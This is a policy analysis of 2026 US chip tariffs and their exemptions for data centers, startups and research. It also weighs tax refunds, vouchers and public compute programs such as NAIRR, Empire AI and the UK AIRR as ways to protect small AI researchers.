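An importer claims an exemption by declaring one of seven codes.

| Code | Exempt use in the United States | Definition in the customs guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 9903.79.03 | Data centers | More than 100 megawatts of new load for AI |
| 9903.79.04 | Repairs or replacements | None |
| 9903.79.05 | Research and development | Systematic study, or development of useful products, services or methods |
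| 9903.79.06 | Startups | "Emerging growth companies" under securities law |
| 9903.79.07 | Consumer uses outside data centers | Includes gaming, personal computers, workstations and cars |
| 9903.79.08 | Civil industry outside data centers | Includes factory robots and machinery |
| 9903.79.09 | Public sector | None |

The data-center exemption has a minimum size of 100 megawatts but no maximum. A 100-megawatt site can run the equivalent of about 90,000 H100s, based on the ratio of chips to power in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, and costs about $3.8 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt. The load also has to be new, so an operator that fills an existing 150-megawatt building with newer chips might not qualify, although it could try to use the exemption for replacements.

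The legal test for a "startup" allows far larger companies than the word suggests. *Emerging Growth Companies* (2024), from the SEC, the US securities regulator, sets the ceiling at $1.235 billion in annual revenue. Companies that had sold shares to the public under a registration statement by December 8, 2011 do not qualify. A company can keep its status for five fiscal years after going public, unless it outgrows the limits sooner.

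Private companies seem to qualify. According to Deloitte's *Emerging Growth Companies*, a private company preparing to go public generally meets the definition if its revenue is below the ceiling and it has issued no more than $1 billion in nonconvertible debt, such as ordinary bonds, over three years. It is less clear whether nonprofits qualify, because the definition covers an "issuer", according to an SEC rule published by GovInfo, and in securities law that means someone who issues or plans to issue securities. A research charity with no shares or bonds probably isn't an issuer. A university that has sold bonds might be, but a large one could exceed the revenue ceiling.

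The charity could still use the research exemption, which has no size limit and does not require the work to be academic, public or nonprofit. It covers the systematic use of knowledge to produce useful services, including developing prototypes. A frontier lab does this when it trains its next model. The exemption would not obviously cover the chips that then run the finished model for customers, but the lab could put those in a data center of more than 100 megawatts.

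### Four buyers

A university that orders a server with eight H200s for its computer science department should owe no tariff, because the department does research. If the server costs $300,000, the exemption is worth $75,000. But the university rarely imports the server itself. A distributor that imports fifty servers for stock doesn't yet know whether a university or a bank will buy them. If it pays the tariff to be safe and adds it to the price, the university ends up covering the tariff despite being entitled to the exemption.

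A cloud company with a 20-megawatt data center is too small for the data-center exemption but might qualify as a startup. Twenty megawatts can power about 18,000 H100-equivalents, and renting them all out at $2.50 an hour would bring in about $400 million a year, well below the revenue ceiling for startups. An otherwise identical company that went public in 2015 would not qualify, because its five years of eligibility are over. It would have to claim its customers' exemptions, which is possible if a university has reserved a block of chips for research but much harder if the customers change every hour.

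If that older company couldn't prove an exempt use, it would pay $7,500 on a $30,000 H200, or about 23 cents for each hour of use over five years at 10 percent interest. It would struggle to pass the tax on to customers, because its larger competitors could offer the same chip without it. Its customers might pay no more, but the company would earn less and have less reason to expand. It could avoid the tax by renting space in someone else's 150-megawatt data center, if customs officials measured the whole site rather than just the tenant's part.

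A young lab worth billions can legally qualify as a startup. Suppose it has raised $5 billion by selling shares and has $50 million in revenue. The SEC counts only the revenue on the income statement, according to its *Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act Frequently Asked Questions*, so the company's valuation and the money from its investors don't matter. The lab could buy 50,000 H200s for $1.5 billion and save $375 million in tariffs. If it financed the purchase with bonds instead, it would lose its startup status once it had issued more than $1 billion of them.

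A fast-growing lab wouldn't lose the startup exemption immediately. In a guide for companies going public, the law firm Gibson Dunn (2024) notes that a company exceeding the revenue ceiling keeps its status until the last day of that fiscal year. A lab whose revenue passed $1.235 billion in March could keep importing as a startup through December. After that, it could claim the research exemption.

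A hyperscaler has too much revenue to qualify as a startup, but it builds many sites above 100 megawatts and does a lot of research. If one of its small data centers met no exemption, it could install chips outside the taxed ranges there and put its H200s in a larger one.

The buyer most likely to owe the tariff on chips that stay in the country is therefore an established mid-sized company, such as a bank or an old web-hosting firm, that uses them for ordinary business in a small data center. Someone worried about concentration would want nearly the opposite. Small users who rent from Amazon or Google fare better because they benefit from the exemption for large sites, so the tariff's definitions favor large owners of compute more clearly than they favor large users.

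### What $143 billion of imports can show

Importers paid almost no tariff on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the United States in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*. A 25 percent tariff on all of them would have come to $35.8 billion.

Hsiao attributes this to the data-center exemption, but the technical ranges must also explain part of it. A server full of B200s needs no exemption because the tariff doesn't cover it. Customs officials could separate the two causes because importers must use a different code, 9903.79.02, for products outside the ranges. If most of the $143.2 billion entered under that code, the exemptions had little effect.

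Either way, the figure is evidence about how to draft a tax, not about how buyers respond to one. The hyperscalers kept buying because they were exempt or their chips weren't covered, so their purchases don't show that they would keep buying if they had to pay a 25 percent tariff. The figures also don't show whether universities would cut back more than the labs, since universities were mostly exempt too.

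A broader tariff that kept the 100-megawatt line could provide a better test. Economists could compare data centers just below the line, which would pay the tariff, with exempt ones just above it. But builders would move projects above the line to avoid the tax, so the two groups would soon stop being comparable.

The incentive to move would be large, since CCIA estimates that the tariff would add 15.6 percent to construction costs. CCIA gets this figure by assuming that computing equipment makes up 78 percent of a data center's cost and that 80 percent of that equipment is imported, then applying the 25 percent tariff, as The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* explains. At $38 million per megawatt, a 95-megawatt data center would cost about $3.6 billion plus $560 million in tariffs, while a 101-megawatt one would cost about $3.8 billion and owe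 no tariff.

Any company planning a site between about 87 and 100 megawatts would save money by making it bigger. Unlike most tax cliffs, which discourage growth, this one would reward companies for building more compute than they wanted. That would be counterproductive if the tax is meant to slow AI.

### The planned second phase

The January tariff was supposed to be the first of two phases. Under the proclamation, the second phase would follow trade negotiations and impose broader tariffs at a "significant" rate. An offset program would lower tariffs for companies that invest in US chip production.

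The Commerce Department had until July 1 to update the president on the market for data-center chips, so he could decide whether to change the first tariff. In late August, The Next Web noted that the department had published neither that update nor any details of the offsets. Around the same time, Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops* reported that the new tariffs might cover data-center servers, laptops and game consoles. The exemption for data centers might also end, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*.

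Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick outlined a new exemption on September 2. Companies that produce in the United States would pay nothing, while those that don't build there should expect tariffs, The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reported. In early December the broader tariff was still a threat. Trump warned that companies without US plants could face rates up to 300 percent, depending on the industry, according to Lee (2026) in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*.

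Small users such as universities cannot afford to earn such an offset by building a chip factory. TSMC announced another $100 billion for its Arizona site during Trump's visit on December 4, which could bring its total there to $365 billion (Stimson 2026, *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*). A hyperscaler might be able to earn an exemption if the rules allowed it, for example by paying for part of a factory in return for a share of its output.

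Small users could still benefit if the exemption belonged to the chipmaker. If TSMC's investment made all its chips tax-free, a university that bought an Nvidia server would avoid the tariff along with everyone else. Suppose instead that TSMC had a tax-free allowance of one million chips and American buyers wanted two million. Since some buyers would have to take taxed chips, TSMC and Nvidia could charge the taxed price for all of them and keep the difference on the exempt ones. Only a buyer large enough to bargain for a share of the allowance would pay less.

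An offset also has to define what counts as an investment, and companies may change their plans. SK hynix, a Korean memory chip maker, had planned to spend about $45 billion on two factories in New York through its subsidiary Solidigm. Lee reports that Solidigm dropped the plan after SK hynix struggled to get US permission to ship equipment to its factory in China. If SK hynix had already received tax-free imports in return for the promise, the government would have had to decide whether to collect the tax it had waived. SK hynix is still building a $4 billion plant in Indiana, but it doesn't expect mass production there until the second half of 2029.

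In October, CCIA, whose members include companies that would pay the tariff, asked the administration to keep the data-center exemption in all future tariffs, extend it to every input a data center needs, and drop the 100-megawatt minimum. It also wants the same exemption from a separate set of tariffs aimed at other countries' excess production. That request may be less urgent now, since Electronic Times, a Korean newspaper, reported in November that those tariffs leave out semiconductors and IT equipment.

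Dropping the exemption's minimum size would help the 20-megawatt cloud company and remove the reward for building past 100 megawatts, but it would also leave almost nothing to tax. Someone who wants to raise money or slow the labs without making compute more concentrated would do better to drop the exemption for large data centers and keep one for small users.

CCIA argues that taxing data centers would cost the country about $180 billion a year in lost investment and output, twice its June estimate, partly because construction plans have grown. The Next Web calls the June estimate advocacy with a methodology attached, and points out that the 80 percent import share is also an estimate. Even if the figure is much too high, it shows how much the industry thinks it has at stake.

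### Keeping an exemption narrow

Someone has to prove that a chip goes to an exempt use, but White & Case found nothing in the tariff's instructions about how importers should do this. The proclamation lets the commerce secretary decide whether certificates are necessary. For some other imports, such as duty-free farm machinery, customs officials require importers to keep and submit documents that show the actual use.

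An exemption based on use is easier to check for farm machinery than for GPUs, because a tractor part usually ends up in a tractor, while a GPU can be used to train an experimental model one day and generate advertisements the next. A law could exempt a chip if most of its hours went to research, or tax it in proportion to its non-research hours, but either rule would require usage records. University clusters generally keep such records to share time among users, but a department with a single server may not.

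The export rule for chips sold to China already requires sellers to make technical, business and end-user certifications, including the identity of customers' remote users in certain countries, according to Mayer Brown (2026). A domestic certificate could be much simpler. The buyer could give its name and tax number, the number of chips, their location and their intended use, and agree to pay the tax if any of this changed.

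That promise matters because an exemption makes resale profitable. If the tax raises the market price of a $30,000 chip to $37,500, an exempt university can buy 1,000 chips and sell them the next day for a profit of $7.5 million. The law could require exempt buyers to pay the waived tax on any chip they resell within, say, three years. Renting would need the same treatment, since a startup could import chips tax-free and rent them all to a frontier lab. Some startups already rent out surplus servers, so officials would struggle to distinguish a scheme to avoid the tax from a business that bought more chips than it needed.

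Lobbying can also widen an exemption after it has passed. The commerce secretary doesn't need a vote in Congress to exempt any other use he decides will strengthen the US supply chain. At CCIA's 15.6 percent, an exemption is worth nearly $600 million to the owner of a single 100-megawatt data center and $75,000 to the department buying a server, so only the data center's owner can afford to spend years arguing over a definition.

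Each added exemption leaves fewer chips to tax. If exempt buyers account for 10 percent of chip sales, a government needs a rate of 22.2 percent to raise what a 20 percent tax on everyone would raise, assuming sales don't change. If they account for 90 percent, it needs a rate of 200 percent. At that rate, more of the buyers who still had to pay the tax would try to get an exemption or would move their work to an exempt data center.

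The effect on concentration also depends on who is exempt. In the earlier example where small users are much more sensitive to price than the labs, a flat 20 percent chip tax reduces the small users' share of compute from 10 to 9.6 percent. Exempting the small users and taxing the labs would raise that share to 10.2 percent, while exempting only the labs would reduce it to 9.4 percent.

An exemption limited to universities and nonprofit research groups would reduce tax revenue only slightly, because they hold little of the world's compute. Officials could check buyers against a public list, and a frontier lab would have trouble passing itself off as a university. A cap of 1,000 chips per institution would also limit the gain from fraud. The exemption would not help startups, and it would help renters only if cloud companies could claim it on their behalf.

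## Returning the revenue as compute or grants

A third remedy is to charge every buyer the same rate and spend part of the revenue on small users. This would take only a small part of what the tax raises. But existing public compute programs are much smaller than the refunds would be, they mostly serve academics, and the slowest take years to deliver.

### What a refund would cost

Under a single percentage rate, each group's share of the tax paid equals its share of taxed spending. If small users account for 10 percent of that spending, refunding all the tax they pay costs 10 percent of the revenue, whether the rate is 5 percent or 50. If sellers absorb some of the tax, prices rise by less than the full tax, so a smaller refund would compensate small users.

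The United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of about $286 billion. A 20 percent tax would raise roughly $57 billion a year if imports stayed the same, and a full refund for small users would cost roughly $5.7 billion. If academics alone accounted for 0.5 percent of the spending (an invented figure), their refund would cost about $290 million. The import category probably also includes ordinary servers, so a tax on accelerators alone might raise half as much or less, and the refunds would be smaller too.

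These sums are large by the standards of public science. Congress gave the National Science Foundation (NSF) $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*. Federal Budget IQ lists $30 million of that for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers free computing time. The academics' refund would be more than nine times NAIRR's $30 million, enough to rent about 13,000 H100s all year at $2.50 an hour each.

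A refund that fully restored small users' compute would do as much for their share as an exemption.

### Cash, vouchers, grants and clusters

Suppose a research group spends $100,000 a year on GPUs at $2.50 an hour, which buys 40,000 hours. If the tax raises the rent by 7.5 percent, to about $2.69, the group can afford about 37,200 hours. It needs another $7,500 to buy as many as before.

The government could refund 19 cents for every hour the group rents, but that would bring the price back to $2.50 and remove the tax's incentive to economize. A fixed payment of $7,500, based on the group's past use, would keep that incentive. The payment would let the group still buy 40,000 hours, but the group would save $2.69 for each hour it did without and could spend the savings on a student. However, a formula based on past use gives nothing to a new group.

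A small voucher for compute works almost like cash, because the group can use the voucher for compute and spend $7,500 of its own money on something else. The restriction to compute matters only if the voucher is worth more than the group would have spent on compute anyway. That would be true of the many academics who have no cloud budget.

| Form of help | Who could qualify | How soon it could arrive | Reason to economize |
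|---|---|---|---|
| Refund per chip or hour | Anyone with a receipt, including renters | After each claim | The same as without the tax |
| Fixed cash payment | Anyone on an official list | When the tax begins | Full, since recipients keep what they save |
| Compute voucher | Anyone on an official list | When the tax begins, if chips are available | Full for a small voucher, weak for a large one |
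| Research grant | Groups that win a competition | Often a year or more | Strong if the money can pay for other things |
| Public cluster | Members or approved applicants | Years to build, then weeks | Weak if time is free |

Competitive grants are a clumsy way to compensate researchers for a tax this small, since few would write a full proposal to recover $7,500. Public clusters can run open models, but a group that tests a commercial model has to buy tokens from its developer, which it can't do with free GPU-hours.

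The tax would also apply to a public cluster's chips unless the law exempted them. New York's newest academic machine has four racks of 72 GPUs each. At about $4 million a rack, a 20 percent tax would add $3.2 million to the machine's $40 million cost.

### The National AI Research Resource

NSF launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. By its second anniversary, 13 other federal agencies and 28 private contributors had joined, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch 2026) reports that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. A listing by the grant-search service Granted AI puts the pilot's capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 billion billion operations per second. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it is equivalent to roughly 3,800 H100s, about 0.2 percent of the compute OpenAI used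 at the end of 2025.

Demand has exceeded supply since the beginning. When NSF announced the first 35 projects in May 2024, its director said reviewers had approved 50 but the agency lacked the resources to support them all, MeriTalk reported. Around the end of its first year, the pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved about 350. That approval rate is much higher than the 19 percent for ordinary NSF grants in fiscal 2025, though some applicants may have received less computing time than they wanted.

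Much of the compute is donated. The cloud company Voltage Park promised one million H100-hours, according to NSF, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. If a chip tax raised compute rental prices by 7.5 percent, Microsoft's credits would buy about 7 percent less, but Voltage Park's pledge would not shrink because it is set in hours.

In September 2026 NSF began turning the pilot into a permanent program by awarding $35 million over five years for an operations center. The money pays for coordination, a website and user support, but no chips. NSF is also offering $100 million for state and regional AI hubs, but Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* points out that this covers coordination and training, and that members have to supply their own compute. Under a chip tax, a hub's members could receive a federal grant and still pay more for every GPU.

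### New York, California and the United Kingdom

New York's Empire AI is a consortium of ten universities and research institutions with more than $500 million in public and private backing. Its first system, Alpha, now has 192 GPUs and has supported more than 130 projects. The second, Beta, has 288 newer GPUs. More than 300 projects were waiting to use Beta when it opened, according to the governor's office (*Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online*, 2026).

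Empire AI charges 50 cents an hour for one of Alpha's GPUs, according to Columbia University's *Empire AI*, and Columbia pays half. Its researchers pay the other 25 cents, compared with a median on-demand price of $3.38 for an H100 in August, so they have only a little reason to economize. A Columbia project can initially request the equivalent of 2,000 hours on Alpha, which is twice what the *In-Training Defenses* experiments took but a tenth of what one of Tice and colleagues' training runs took. The discount on those hours is more than ten times what the tax would add to the price of the same rental. However, only full-time Columbia researchers who are eligible to lead projects can apply through the university, so an independent safety nonprofit cannot.

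California has not built a public computing cluster, but a 2025 statute creates a consortium to plan one, called CalCompute, and sets a deadline of January 1, 2027 for the consortium's report. According to the text published by CounselStack, the section takes effect only once the state appropriates money for it. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) has no CalCompute item among the proposals for the agency responsible.

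The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is larger and easier for outsiders to use. Its Isambard-AI machine in Bristol has 5,444 GPUs, according to *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), and the government has promised an extra £1 billion to expand the country's public compute twentyfold by 2030. There appear to be no published figures on how many applicants succeed, but Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes three ways to apply:

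- Researchers in universities, companies and other UK organizations can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours for three months.
- Small and medium-sized organizations can get up to 20,000 GPU-hours for three months.
- Projects that fit the government's "AI for Science" priorities can get between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours for six or twelve months.

A British safety nonprofit could use the first route, though 10,000 hours would cover only half of one of Tice and colleagues' runs. The largest award would cover 70 runs of that size.

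Some British rules reward teams for using more compute. UKRI, the funding agency that runs the scheme, offers a one-time 50 percent top-up to projects that have used more than 90 percent of their hours. Startup Mag reports that, on another route, a team new to AIRR gets its full award only after showing in the first month that it can use the machines at scale, for example by consuming at least 10,000 GPU-hours. These rules keep expensive machines from standing idle, but they also give a team a reason to keep running jobs after it finds a more efficient method.

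### Would the money reach researchers?

A legislature that passes a chip tax may spend the revenue on something other than compute or grants, but Congress has earmarked fees before. NSF pays for some science scholarships out of visa fees for skilled foreign workers, and NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request* puts that program at $112.85 million. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division may keep all the merger filing fees it collects in fiscal 2026. A standing law earmarks the visa fees, while the permission to keep merger fees is in a one-year spending bill that Congress would have to renew. A chip tax would need an earmark in standing law to give researchers much security.

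Even a permanent earmark can't stop Congress from cutting other support. For fiscal 2027, the administration requested $3.96 billion in regular NSF funding, including $655 million for AI, and the total is less than half the 2026 amount. If $290 million of chip-tax money arrived and Congress cut the AI budget by the same amount, researchers would gain nothing. Congress rejected a similar request to cut NSF the year before, but a new source of money would make such a cut easier to defend. Offsetting cuts seem a more serious danger than an outright refusal to earmark.

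### How long help takes

NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited proposals for the operations center in September 2025, and NSF made the award a year later. New York approved the money for Empire AI's Beta system in June 2025, CNYBJ reported. RPI, a member of the consortium, expected the system in April 2026, but it was not fully online until August. Empire AI's permanent site has been delayed from 2027 to early 2028.

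Prices can change much faster than that. Because of the rise in H100 rents, a grant fixed in dollars in October 2025 bought over a quarter less compute by the following March. Awards in GPU-hours protect the recipient from this, but someone still has to pay the higher rent.

Programs that already have machines can provide compute quickly. The British route for small companies has weekly reviews and a target of providing resources within two weeks, according to Ben-Joseph's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR Supercomputers*. A chip tax also affects compute rents gradually. A government that set up the payments before it began collecting the tax could therefore have help ready in time, but it would have to find the first year's money elsewhere.

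### Who decides which research counts

An independent researcher may want to study something the government would prefer to ignore. Britain's largest awards go mostly to fields such as fusion, medicine and quantum technology, and AI safety doesn't appear on the published list. NSF's 2027 request would close its directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences and transfer the continuing grants that match the administration's priorities. A researcher studying how AI affects voters might reasonably worry about depending on such a program.

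NAIRR has provided compute for some safety work. One recipient was the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. Another was a University of Louisiana team that showed how attackers could make coding assistants insert malicious code. Safety researchers can therefore get public compute, but these examples don't show how many were turned away.

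Officials have less influence if they distribute the money by formula. Empire AI gives each institution, including Columbia, the same yearly allocation of 700,000 units, and Columbia decides which of its projects get time. A chip-tax fund could give every eligible research group a fixed allowance. Some allowances would go to weak projects, but groups wouldn't need approval for their topics.

### When there are no chips to rent

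If chip production is fixed, giving small users more money can't increase the total amount of compute, but it can shift some compute from the labs to them. Suppose there are 100 units to rent at a price of 1, and small users spend 10 while the labs spend 90. The government then gives small users 1 more to spend on compute. If the labs have fixed budgets, the price rises by 1 percent and small users end up with 10.9 units. If the labs' demand is less sensitive to price, with an elasticity of −0.3, the price rises by 2.7 percent and small users end up with 10.7 units.

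The result is much worse if small users can't bid for the same chips as the labs. If cloud companies set aside only 10 units for short rentals and have committed the rest to long contracts, the extra money raises small users' rents by 10 percent and gets them no more compute. The shortage in spring 2026 was close to this, and a one-year voucher couldn't have covered the three-year commitments that some cloud companies wanted.

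A government can avoid this by reserving capacity in advance, through its own cluster or a long contract, and dividing that capacity among small users. A thousand groups that each need a few GPUs for a month could fill a contract that none of them could sign alone. The reservation would take chips from other renters, but in a shortage, small users would gain more from guaranteed access than from a refund of a tax that sellers were mostly absorbing.

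### Refunds and exemptions compared

Refunds and exemptions both require the government to define which users count as small and to keep large ones from posing as small. A large lab could collect a startup's refund by renting compute through it, just as it could use the startup's exemption. Companies would also lobby to qualify for either one.

A refund avoids the difficulties of exempting some buyers at the border. Every importer pays the tax, so a distributor doesn't have to know whether a server will go to a university or a bank, and no one can buy untaxed chips to resell at a profit. A developer that rents compute can receive the money directly, without relying on a cloud company to pass on its savings. If the payment is fixed, a fraudulent claim can cost the government no more than that amount, while a fraudulent claim to an unlimited exemption could cover a whole data center.

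An exemption needs no annual appropriation, and the buyer never has to pay the tax first. Without one, a department that buys a $300,000 server under a 20 percent chip tax might need up to $45,000 more before it could claim anything back. It would make sense to exempt servers that universities buy for themselves, up to a cap, and to give cash or reserved compute to everyone who rents.
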